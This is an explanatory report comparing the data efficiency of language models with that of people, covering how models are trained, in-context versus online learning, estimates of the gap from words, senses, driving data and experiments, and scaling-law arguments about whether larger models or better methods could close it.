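# Data efficiency and online learning in AI systems: how large the gap with humans is, how to check for progress, and whether investment will close it

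## How language models learn, and the two limits in question

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a given text continues. Chatbots, coding assistants and the "agents" that do office work on a computer run on these models. A model's abilities depend on its *weights* (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the others. Training adjusts these numbers, and the developer normally stops adjusting them at release.

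The way developers make these models gives them two well-known limits compared with people. Their *data efficiency* (often called "sample efficiency") is low, meaning they need far more examples to reach a given level of skill. They also lack *online learning*, meaning their weights do not update from experience as it arrives while people are using them.

### From random numbers to a released model

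Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish these. The numbers below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and are for the larger version, which has 32 billion weights.

The weights start out random. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the longest phase, the model reads text as *tokens*, units somewhat shorter than a word on average. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), training maximises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) over all positions t, where x is the text and θ stands for the weights. Each training example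 is therefore a single token together with the tokens before it, and nobody has to label it because the text supplies the answer.

Olmo's training text consisted of web pages from mid-2013 to late 2024, academic papers, code and a few other sources. Filtering and removing duplicates cut the web pages from 252.6 billion to 9.7 billion. The model processed 1,024 stretches of 8,192 tokens before each change to its weights, or about 8.4 million predictions per change. The developers stopped training after 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 650,000 changes.

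Two shorter stages kept the same objective but used different text. The first, "midtraining", used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering. The developers did this twice in parallel and averaged the resulting weights, and the model's score on their set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 69.7. The second stage used another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, to extend the *context window*, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000. The mathematics score fell to 61.4 during this stage, so a later round of training can undo some of the gains from an earlier one.

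At this point the model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on prompts paired with complete worked answers, which makes the tokens of each answer more probable given its prompt. Olmo's fine-tuning used about 2.25 million examples, many with answers that other language models had written. A preference stage followed, with 200,000 prompts that each came with a better and a worse answer. This stage adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

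The last stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Each training example is a task whose outcome a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model sees no worked answer. It makes several complete attempts, called *rollouts*, and the program scores each one 1 for success or 0 for failure. Olmo's training then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

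This method takes a lot of computation to produce a signal. Olmo's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and every token in a rollout received the same credit or blame. Producing the attempts took 20 machines with eight chips each. Learning from them took 8 such machines, which spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new attempts. The stage drew on about 105,000 tasks. Another language model graded the conversational ones, so "verifiable" applies only loosely to them. After the first release, the developers continued training on the same tasks for another 21 days, and the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1. Performance was still improving when they stopped because they had run out of computing power.

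Other developers vary the details, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the same sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and a preference or reinforcement stage as typical of recent models. The weights do not change after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on them.

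### Monday's correction

Suppose a wholesaler hires a new employee to prepare invoices and starts using a model for the same job that week. The firm has rules that no outsider could guess. Orders above €5,000 need a purchase-order number, one customer wants freight on a separate line, and credit notes carry the delivery date. On Monday morning both get these rules wrong, and the accountant corrects them. By the afternoon both get the rules right.

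The model has improved through *in-context learning*, which often needs only one correction. The accountant's corrections are now in the model's context window, where they influence every later prediction in that session. The weights have not changed since Sunday. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this ability in 2020, according to Transformer.

On Tuesday the accountant opens a new session. The employee still applies the rules, but the model's context window is empty, so it leaves out the purchase-order number again. Similarly, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that researchers who write a paper with a model's help have to put that paper back into the context when they start a follow-up.

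The firm could keep a file of rules for the model to consult. Commercial chatbots that appear to remember their users do something similar, storing notes in a separate database. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this approach on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, each of which an agent attempted four times. The agent could search about 700 policy documents throughout. The success rate of one strong model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% when it could also write itself notes after each attempt and received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

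That is a real gain with no change to the weights. However, the later attempts repeated the same tasks, so the notes could already contain the solution, and the authors work for the company that makes the note-keeping system. Even on repeated tasks, a second model, Mistral Large, solved only 22 of the 84 it had failed without notes, so having notes that could contain the solution is apparently often not enough to complete a task.

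The employee's overnight learning corresponds to a different process, in which a model updates its weights during use. A model capable of this would have changed on Monday, so on Tuesday it would still put in the purchase-order number, even with an empty context and no file to consult. General-purpose models do not learn this way after release, though a few narrow products do. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, gives the example of Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits to programmers. Cursor Tab keeps learning from which suggestions its users accept, over more than 400 million requests a day.

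The word "learning" covers changes to the weights before release, adaptation within a session that leaves the weights alone, and changes to the weights during use. Claims about AI progress often switch between these meanings. A model that picks up a new programming language from a manual in its context window has shown in-context learning, but this is little evidence of whether it could retain the language. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use persistence to decide what counts as learning. Extra computation at the time of use may improve an answer, but it usually leaves the system unchanged. They count lasting external notes as learning because they look at the whole system around the model. That choice is defensible, but it means a company can truthfully say that its product "learns from experience" even if the model's weights never change.

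*Continual learning*, a related term, means learning new things one after another without losing what came before. In the classical formulation that Hou and colleagues set out, tasks arrive in a sequence. After the k-th task, the learner should have a low total error on all k of them, even though it can no longer freely go back to the data for the earlier ones. The difficulty is that networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

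Online learning concerns when a model's weights are updated, and continual learning concerns whether the model keeps what it learned before. A system can do either without the other. An invoicing model that updated its weights every night, but within a week could no longer write a polite reminder to a late payer, would be learning online and failing at continual learning. A laboratory that trains last year's model further on this year's news, while taking care to preserve what the model already learned, is attempting continual learning without online learning. Many authors ignore the distinction. Patel, for example, defines continual learning as updating weights from deployment, which this report calls online learning.

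### Why one job does not supply enough data

The accountant's corrections would provide very little data for updating the model's weights. If the accountant makes 200 corrections in the first month, at 500 tokens each, they total 100,000 tokens. That is a little over 1% of what Olmo processed for a single update to its weights in pretraining. Olmo's reinforcement stage had about 500 times as many tasks as the accountant has corrections.

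These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the model. Pretraining starts from random numbers, whereas the invoicing model can already read English and draw up an ordinary invoice, so it only has to learn the firm's peculiarities. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples does change how a model behaves. But the employee needed to hear most of the rules only once, and could probably work out from them how the firm would want to handle a case nobody had mentioned. *Large language models are general but not that general* observes that people generalise more widely than models do after seeing vastly less text. Patel puts the difference in training at a factor of a million, though he asserts the figure there without deriving it.

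Laboratories make up for low data efficiency by training on more data, which the firm cannot do. RLVR works when a thousand copies of a model can attempt a thousand identical copies of a task, as they can with a software project. The firm cannot rerun the same invoice with the same customer after a mistake. It gets one real test of the work, weeks later, when the customer pays on time or the auditor raises no objection, and that result has many possible causes. Patel calls the property this work lacks "grindability", and argues that most skills outside coding and mathematics lack it too.

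Developers can train some office skills before release. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice browsing the web or making financial models in Excel. This practice may well teach a model to operate invoicing software, but it cannot teach the wholesaler's freight rule, because that rule appears in no training set.

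The two limits are connected because learning in the weights takes an enormous number of examples, and a single job yields little data. A model therefore has to be more data-efficient to learn a job in its weights. In-context learning is efficient enough, but it takes far more memory to store what the model picks up. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, so a million tokens of invoices and corrections would need about 320 gigabytes. The same model's weights come to 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. The figure for the weights is just their size divided by the amount of training text, not a measure of what the model retained, and newer designs also compress the working memory. Still, the contrast helps explain why nobody can let a session run for years.

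A system can have either data efficiency or online learning without the other. Cursor Tab learns online despite poor data efficiency, because millions of requests all bear on the same narrow question and the company can pool them. The wholesaler has nobody to pool data with. A model with excellent data efficiency might still have fixed weights, since each update risks forgetting and, as Tablan and colleagues stress, requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks. Better data efficiency therefore looks necessary for a model to learn one firm's work in its weights, but it is clearly not sufficient.

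Some would argue that these limits don't need solving. Employees often take six months to become useful, so if a context window could hold six months of work, a model could learn a job without any change to its weights. Patel says the laboratories are now betting partly on this, and he doubts it will work.

Anyone who has to plan around these limits when hiring, investing or regulating needs answers to three questions. How large is the gap between people and models, once we define what counts as data for each? Is the gap shrinking, or do new models do better mainly because developers train them on more and better examples? Will investment close the gap, when so much of the money pays for examples that a more efficient learner would not need?

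## Counting the gap between human and machine learning

The obvious measure of the gap is the ratio of the data a model trained on to the data a person took in while learning the same skill. People disagree widely about what to count as data for each. Published counts range from a model needing close to a million times more data than a person to a child receiving 170 times more data than a model.

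### Words and tokens

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years is about 105,000 hours, so the person takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Patel compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train the leading models. The ratio of training tokens to words is 50,000 at ten trillion tokens and 500,000 at a hundred trillion.

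His own summary, "close to a million fold", requires a corpus of about 200 trillion tokens. Some unpublished corpus may be that large, but those of open models whose makers give a figure are much smaller. Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens give a ratio of about 27,000. The largest corpus listed in a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong is that of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, at 40 trillion tokens.

The number of words people take in also varies. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children hear up to about a million words a month, but only about 100,000 where the people around them speak little. By age 20, the total is about 200 million words at the high end and 30 million at the low end. Someone who also reads two or three books a week may reach 400 million. These bounds are rough because Frank extrapolated them from samples. The table shows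 the number of training tokens per human word under each assumption.

| Words by adulthood | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (little speech, no reading) | 330,000 | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| 200 million (Patel's estimate) | 50,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 400 million (constant reader) | 25,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |

The choice of token matters far less. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent open model, gives 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Other recent tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

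None of these ratios holds skill constant. A leading model can draft a contract in Portuguese and debug a compiler, and few people can do both. Part of the training text goes toward a breadth of skill that no person has. The ratio also rises whenever a laboratory adds more text, whether or not its learning method changes. Frank compared people with models trained on half a trillion to a few trillion tokens, and estimated a gap of three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The largest corpora have since grown at least tenfold, while the amount of language children hear has stayed about the same.

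Frank's better evidence comes from small models. He wrote that models trained on a human amount of text could at best produce incoherent continuations and showed no in-context learning. A child who has heard very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. This compares skill at roughly equal amounts of data, so it points to a real difference in efficiency, though it does not measure the size of that difference. Frank adds that researchers usually test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of help, which may exaggerate or hide part of the difference. He expects a gap to remain under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the models' tests after encountering far less language than the models have.

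### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Patel estimates that, counting all of this, a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The ratio for a corpus of 40 trillion tokens then falls from 200,000 to between 100 and 4,000.

That estimate depends on how finely one divides a stream of images and sounds into tokens. A hundred billion tokens is about 260 for every waking second. The LessWrong essay counts bits instead. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that each human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Adjusted for the overlap between the two eyes, the total by age 12 is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, if each token carries four bits of information. By this count, the child has received 15 times as many bits as the model. The figure of 170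 comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun's assumptions, which allow eight times as much information per nerve fibre and use a smaller text corpus.

Counting bits surely overstates how much a child has to learn from, because a child looking at an unchanging kitchen wall keeps receiving bits but learns almost nothing new. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, pointed out in reply to the essay that leading models also train on images. Those images should be counted on the models' side of the ratio.

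His more serious objection is that people can do without most of this data. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory input. Yet people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel makes the same argument. If people can lack nearly all of this data and still have general intelligence, the amount of data cannot explain much.

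This seems right about volume, but it does not show that people could do without sensory experience altogether, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around a room and talks to people who answer. Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words, but he gives no count of signed words, and a child of signing parents may well see as many sentences as another child hears.

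Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* describes a framework by Caroline Rowland and colleagues that attributes children's advantage to the way they learn rather than the volume of data they receive. For example, a baby picks up a toy, hears its name while holding it, and then crawls towards whatever looks interesting next. A blind baby can do most of this. The framework draws together existing findings rather than reporting a new experiment. If it is correct, it explains why people need less data, but it does not justify counting their data differently.

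### Evolution as pretraining

Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a model starts from random weights. Perhaps pretraining only makes up for what people inherit, and we should include evolution's data in the human total.

The usual reply is that the genome is too small. Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for the weights of a leading model. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay hosted by Wellesley College's computer science department, puts it at about 700 megabytes, compared with roughly 12 gigabytes for a small version of Llama with 8 billion weights. The two genome figures differ because its 3 billion or so letters take a byte each as plain text but only two bits each when packed tightly. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses (the connections between its cells), as Patel assumes, the genome has one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

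So the genome cannot contain anything like a set of trained weights. It can hold some skills, since a foal walks within hours of birth, and Frank mentions the theory that infants have inborn expectations about objects and other agents. Patel thinks evolution mainly found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define the errors a learner tries to reduce. But if evolution gave people a better way of learning, they really are more data-efficient, and the objection explains the gap without narrowing it. Only inherited knowledge would justify changing the count, and the genome has little room for it.

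### What a player already knows

Knowledge that people acquire during their lives is harder to set aside. An adult playing a new video game already has decades of knowledge about ladders and keys that a program starting from random numbers lacks.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player fetches a key and opens a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then redrew the graphics in several ways without changing the rules or layout, and recruited 120 people for each version. They didn't tell the players the goal.

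With the original graphics, players finished in 1.8 minutes on average. Replacing recognisable objects with plain coloured blocks raised this to 4.3 minutes, and using misleading pictures, such as ice creams where the spikes had been, raised it to 6.1. When decoy blocks made it unclear which spots held a real object, players took 7.7 minutes. When all the visual cues about objects were removed at once, they took 20 minutes, died 40 times on average and wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

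The researchers also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a simpler game, because the full one was too hard for it. Most of the changes did not significantly affect the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. The agent took about 4 million actions to solve the simpler game, while people took about 3,000, a ratio of roughly 1,300. The researchers did not test people on that game with every cue removed. If people had slowed down by the same factor of 11 as on the full game, the ratio would have dropped to about 120.

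Prior knowledge therefore plausibly accounts for one of the three orders of magnitude here. It may account for more, since even the most confused players knew that things fall and that arrow keys move a character. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game, even though they had already played it hundreds of times. The agent is also old, and later agents learn from far less play.

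Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Twenty hours or sixteen years

Driving is the most common example of the gap, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how much of a driver's earlier life we count. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, but the LessWrong essay objects that people are "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Even counting all 16 years before the first lesson, or about 93,000 waking hours, Patel claims that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data.

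The companies report miles, so converting their totals to hours requires an average speed. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Driving in one of Waymo's datasets averages 12.5 miles an hour, which would put the total at about 22 million hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, according to the LessWrong essay. They probably drive faster, and a guess of 25 miles an hour gives about 400 million hours.

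However, a robotaxi fleet's mileage doesn't show how much driving its models trained on. The fleet drives to sell rides and demonstrate that it is safe, and a model may learn nothing from another quiet trip down the same street. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) reported training their models on 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles. They used only driving with human safety drivers at the wheel, and none of the company's autonomous miles.

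| Machine experience | Hours | Relative to 20 hours of practice | Relative to 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data in Waymo's study | 447,000 | 22,000 times | 5 times |
| Waymo's driverless miles, at 12.5 mph | 22 million | 1.1 million times | 230 times |
| Tesla's supervised miles, at 25 mph | 400 million | 20 million times | 4,300 times |

Once we include the 16 years, only Tesla's mileage supports Patel's claim. The factor of 5 probably makes the machine look more data-efficient than it is. The models in the study received the road as a list of positions, speeds and traffic-light states, which other networks had first learned to extract from the sensors. They were also research models that the team tested in simulation, and the study does not show that this much data is enough to run a robotaxi.

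Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also mentions tens of billions of miles driven in simulation. An estimate of how much real driving a company must record can leave these out, but Byrnes would include them when comparing machines with people. He argues that the 40 million games the game-playing program AlphaZero trained on against itself matter, even if it could have learned the rules from a hundred games. He adds that a person rehearsing a chess game in their head pays little attention to anything else, so the rehearsal takes the place of other experience.

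The two sides also differ in skill, with the machine ahead. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Critics cited by Infobae attribute much of this to automatic emergency braking, and say the human traffic used for comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers. Still, few people would expect a teenager with 20 hours of practice to match that record. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026), Elon Musk has said that safe unsupervised driving may take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because dangerous situations are so varied and rare. If so, most of those miles go towards a standard that no new driver has to meet.

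Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's practice with a fleet's mileage is unfair, but he says nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks someone would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author replied that such a model might be too big for a car's computer, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody appears to have tried this. Two years of non-stop driving would be 17,500 hours, well under the teenager's waking hours but almost 900 times the teenager's practice.

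### The same eight sentences

A fairer test would give educated people and pretrained models the same new material. *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) did this with made-up facts about chess.

The researchers ranked five famous Americans by imaginary chess ability, for instance Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley, Kennedy. Learners saw statements only about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and had to say whether each was true or false. The two names always came in the same order. In the human experiment, 72 people went through the eight statements 20 times and saw the right answer after each response. The researchers fine-tuned three open models, each with about 70 billion weights, on the same statements using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones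 unchanged.

People needed 10 repetitions on average to get more than 90% right, and the fine-tuned models needed 35. When the researchers kept the weights fixed and put the earlier statements and answers in the context window, the models needed only two.

The learners then faced 40 statements covering every pair in both orders. People scored 90% when Einstein ranked above Presley and 86% when he ranked below. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%. The models recalled their training statements perfectly but did no better than chance when the names were swapped, so a model trained on the statement that Lincoln is better than Einstein could not reliably infer that Einstein is worse than Lincoln.

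People who reported keeping the whole ranking in mind scored about 10 points higher than those who did not. When the researchers wrote the ranking into one model's context, it too answered almost perfectly. So the model could use a ranking, but training on the separate statements did not lead it to form one.

The difference between 10 and 35 repetitions is only a rough guide, because Han and McClelland tried just a few training settings and used models from 2024. They also excluded 18 of the 72 people for not learning the statements well enough, which raises the human test scores. The failure on reversed statements is harder to dismiss, since all three models showed it.

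### A first education and one more skill

Estimates that a model needs 200,000 times more data than a person and that it needs 3.5 times more can both be true, because they cover different stages of learning. The larger figure compares learning from scratch, which starts at birth for a person and from random weights for a model. The smaller figure compares people and models that can already read as they learn a few extra facts.

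Patel argues that the gap is also large when learning one more skill. He writes that an educated person does not "need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language", whereas laboratories pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. He infers this from job listings and the revenue of companies that sell such data, and does not measure how many examples a model would need to match one competent employee. Laboratories also want their models to handle every customer's version of a task, which no single employee has to do.

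Olmo's reinforcement stage gives a rough check. It used about 105,000 tasks, around three times as many as a student would meet by solving ten a day for ten years, and the model ended up better at competition mathematics than most students. The gap is small when counted in tasks but again a factor of hundreds or thousands when counted in attempts, since Patel says models make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task where a student might make one or two.

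For in-context learning the gap can disappear or even reverse, as it did with the chess statements, but only until the session ends.

The first-education counts are useful for judging whether laboratories will run out of text, or whether brains have a better learning method than today's models, but they are accurate only to within a factor of ten at best. For robots and cars, hours of recorded experience are more informative than words. Neither count is much help to the wholesaler, who needs to know how many corrections it takes before the model's weights produce the right invoice, including in cases the accountant never mentioned. Han and McClelland's experiment comes closest to measuring this, but it covers only eight sentences about chess.

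## Why training needs so many examples

Several differences between brains and language models could explain why models need so much more data. Brains have more connections than models have weights, they may use a better learning rule, and evolution may have given them useful goals. People also choose much of what they learn next and can rehearse actions in their heads. Size is the easiest of these explanations to check because it is the only one with a formula.

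### What a larger model would save

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, ranging from under 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it:

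L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −log P over the tokens the model has to predict, so lower is better. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constants A and B set the size of the two error terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast each term shrinks as N or D grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The fitted value of E is 1.69, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 18% on average.

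Suppose a developer has reached the lowest loss that a fixed computing budget allows, and now wants to reach the same loss with less data, however large the model has to be. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split, a 1% increase in N paid for by a 1% cut in D leaves the loss unchanged. The increase lowers the size term by α% of its value and the cut raises the data term by β% of its value, so

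α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term. Its data term can grow to that whole sum before the loss gets any worse, which happens when the developer divides D by

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the saving is a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, so with infinitely many weights the developer could use about an eighth of the data.

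Those exponents needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the original training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The corrected exponents are 0.348 and 0.366, each with a standard error of about 0.02, and they change the saving to 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different body of web text with the two exponents set equal, which also gives a saving of 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) presents equal exponents as the key empirical finding of this work. When the exponents are equal, model size accounts for exactly half of the avoidable loss.

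*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) showed that the benefit of extra weights depends on the amount of data, whereas the formula assumes that it does not. Raising the sum of the two error terms to a power k reduced the formula's prediction errors, most of all where a model was very large or very small for its data. An equal loss still requires an equal sum of the two terms, so the expression for the saving stays the same.

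| Fit | α | β | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, first set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, second set of runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The saving is modest in every case. The highest figure, about 14, comes from fitting the uncorrected formula to the first of those two sets of runs.

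In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this to argue that larger models alone won't match human data efficiency. He compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion weights in a leading model, a 20-fold difference. By the formula, making a model 20 times larger would cut the data it needs by a factor of only about 4, and no increase in size could cut it by much more than 10. Since he thinks people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than models, he concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

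Estimates of the brain's size vary widely, but this hardly affects the argument. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) counts 16 billion neurons in the cortex with about 1,000 synapses each, or about 16 trillion synapses. Only a small share of these handle language. Other researchers believe a synapse does the work of thousands of weights. Even if they are right, the brain's size cannot save more data than an infinitely large model would.

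The choice of starting model matters more. To reach a given loss, developers now train smaller models on far more data than would minimize training compute, because smaller models cost less to run. Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per weight, while Besiroglu and colleagues put the compute-optimal ratio at around 20. Much of Olmo's avoidable loss therefore comes from its small size, and an infinitely large model could match it with 15 to 27 times less data, depending on whose scaling-law constants one uses. Olmo's ratio of 27,000 training tokens per human word would fall to between 1,000 and 1,900. Model size could then explain more of the gap with humans than Patel allows, but the remaining gap would still be at least a thousandfold.

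A "different curve" would mean different constants, especially a larger β. Hoffmann and colleagues note that training of this kind could in theory reach an exponent of 0.5, and urge researchers to aim for higher exponents. If β rose from 0.366 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, 3 billion tokens would lower the loss as much as 10 trillion do now. This is only an illustration, since B would probably change too, but it shows that a larger exponent could save much more data than any number of extra weights.

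### What the formula cannot settle

All these fits describe models trained in much the same way, and none of the runs had nearly as little data for its size as the brain does. Someone who takes in 200 million words with 100 trillion synapses has one word for every 500,000 synapses. The formula already failed for the five reconstructed runs with the least data for their size, less than 0.4 tokens per weight, and Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of their main fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further the computing budget is from those of the runs used to fit it.

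However, the five failed runs had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar computing budgets. Nobody knows why, but this suggests that very large models trained in the usual way on little data do worse than the formula predicts, so increasing size alone may not help.

The independent writer Gwern has made the strongest case against Patel's conclusion, in a LessWrong discussion titled *scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*. He says the Chinchilla law describes only one training recipe, which its designers tuned to save computation rather than data. He adds that researchers have since cut data needs about tenfold by averaging several models, training repeatedly on the same text and applying a stronger penalty on large weights. In his view, the law is only "a loose lower bound" on how efficient other methods could be.

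Gwern is right that a formula fitted to one training method cannot rule out a better method. This is compatible with Patel's claim, which was about enlarging current models. As another participant in the discussion pointed out, Patel does not say the gap is impossible to close. To close it, developers will probably have to change how they train models, whether or not the models also get bigger.

Loss is also a questionable way to measure people. According to the corrected formula, a model with 100 trillion weights that read 200 million tokens would predict text about as well as one with 54 million weights that read 1.4 billion. The smaller model would be a very poor one, close in size to the smallest that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by Gwern, observes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to beat people at predicting the next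 token. So people may not be on a better curve for that task. They get far more use out of a mediocre ability to predict text than models do, perhaps because they do better on the few words that matter. This makes it harder to infer anything about people from a formula for loss, and it suggests that what a learner tries to get right may matter as much as how many examples it sees.

### One pass or fail per attempt

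Reinforcement learning is inefficient for a different reason. In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer for each of 10,000 tokens of text, but in RLVR it gets a single pass or fail for a 10,000-token rollout, with no indication of which step was wrong.

We can calculate how much information that result carries. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

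When a model succeeds on half its attempts, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides exactly 1 bit of information on average. At a 1% success rate, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because failure is almost certain. A failure then provides only 0.014 bits and a success 6.6, so most of the information comes from the roughly one attempt in a hundred that succeeds.

Laboratories need many attempts per task because, as with Olmo, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, every attempt fails in 92% of groups of eight but in only 13% of groups of 200. This fits Patel's report of hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. If the model succeeds one time in a million, only about one group of 200 in 5,000 will contain a success. The model therefore needs some chance of success before this training begins, and Patel says this is why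 laboratories buy so many worked examples from experts.

The wholesaler's accountant gives much richer feedback. If there are 1,000 equally likely things wrong with an invoice, telling the employee which one it is conveys about 10 bits of information. At a 1% success rate, pass-or-fail feedback would take more than 120 attempts to convey as much, even if the learner used all of it. A language model can read and apply the accountant's sentence within a session, but RLVR as described here doesn't use it to change the weights. In his December 2025 essay, Patel argues that learning a job requires the ability to learn from feedback that explains what went wrong.

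So sparse rewards could explain why a model makes hundreds or thousands of times as many attempts at each task as a student does. They cannot explain why pretraining takes trillions of tokens, since it doesn't use rewards of this kind. Patel also cites an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much computation for reinforcement learning. Ord based this on benchmark charts for older OpenAI models. Because the estimate measures computation rather than the number of tasks, it is of little use for judging data efficiency.

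### Rules, rewards and choices

The brain may need fewer examples because it has a better way of adjusting its connections. Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how each weight should change. Brains probably do something else, because backpropagation requires precise coordination between distant cells that biologists have not found in the brain. But according to Gwern, the alternatives that researchers have modelled on the brain since 1949 all perform worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. A better rule may exist that nobody has thought of, but the known ones give no reason to expect that a different rule would let networks learn from far fewer examples.

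One participant in the LessWrong discussion calls backpropagation "the wrong learning rule" because it takes three times as much computation as running the model. This objection is mainly about computation. If a rule that required less computation let a developer train a model three times larger on the same hardware, the Chinchilla law suggests the model would need slightly less than half as much data.

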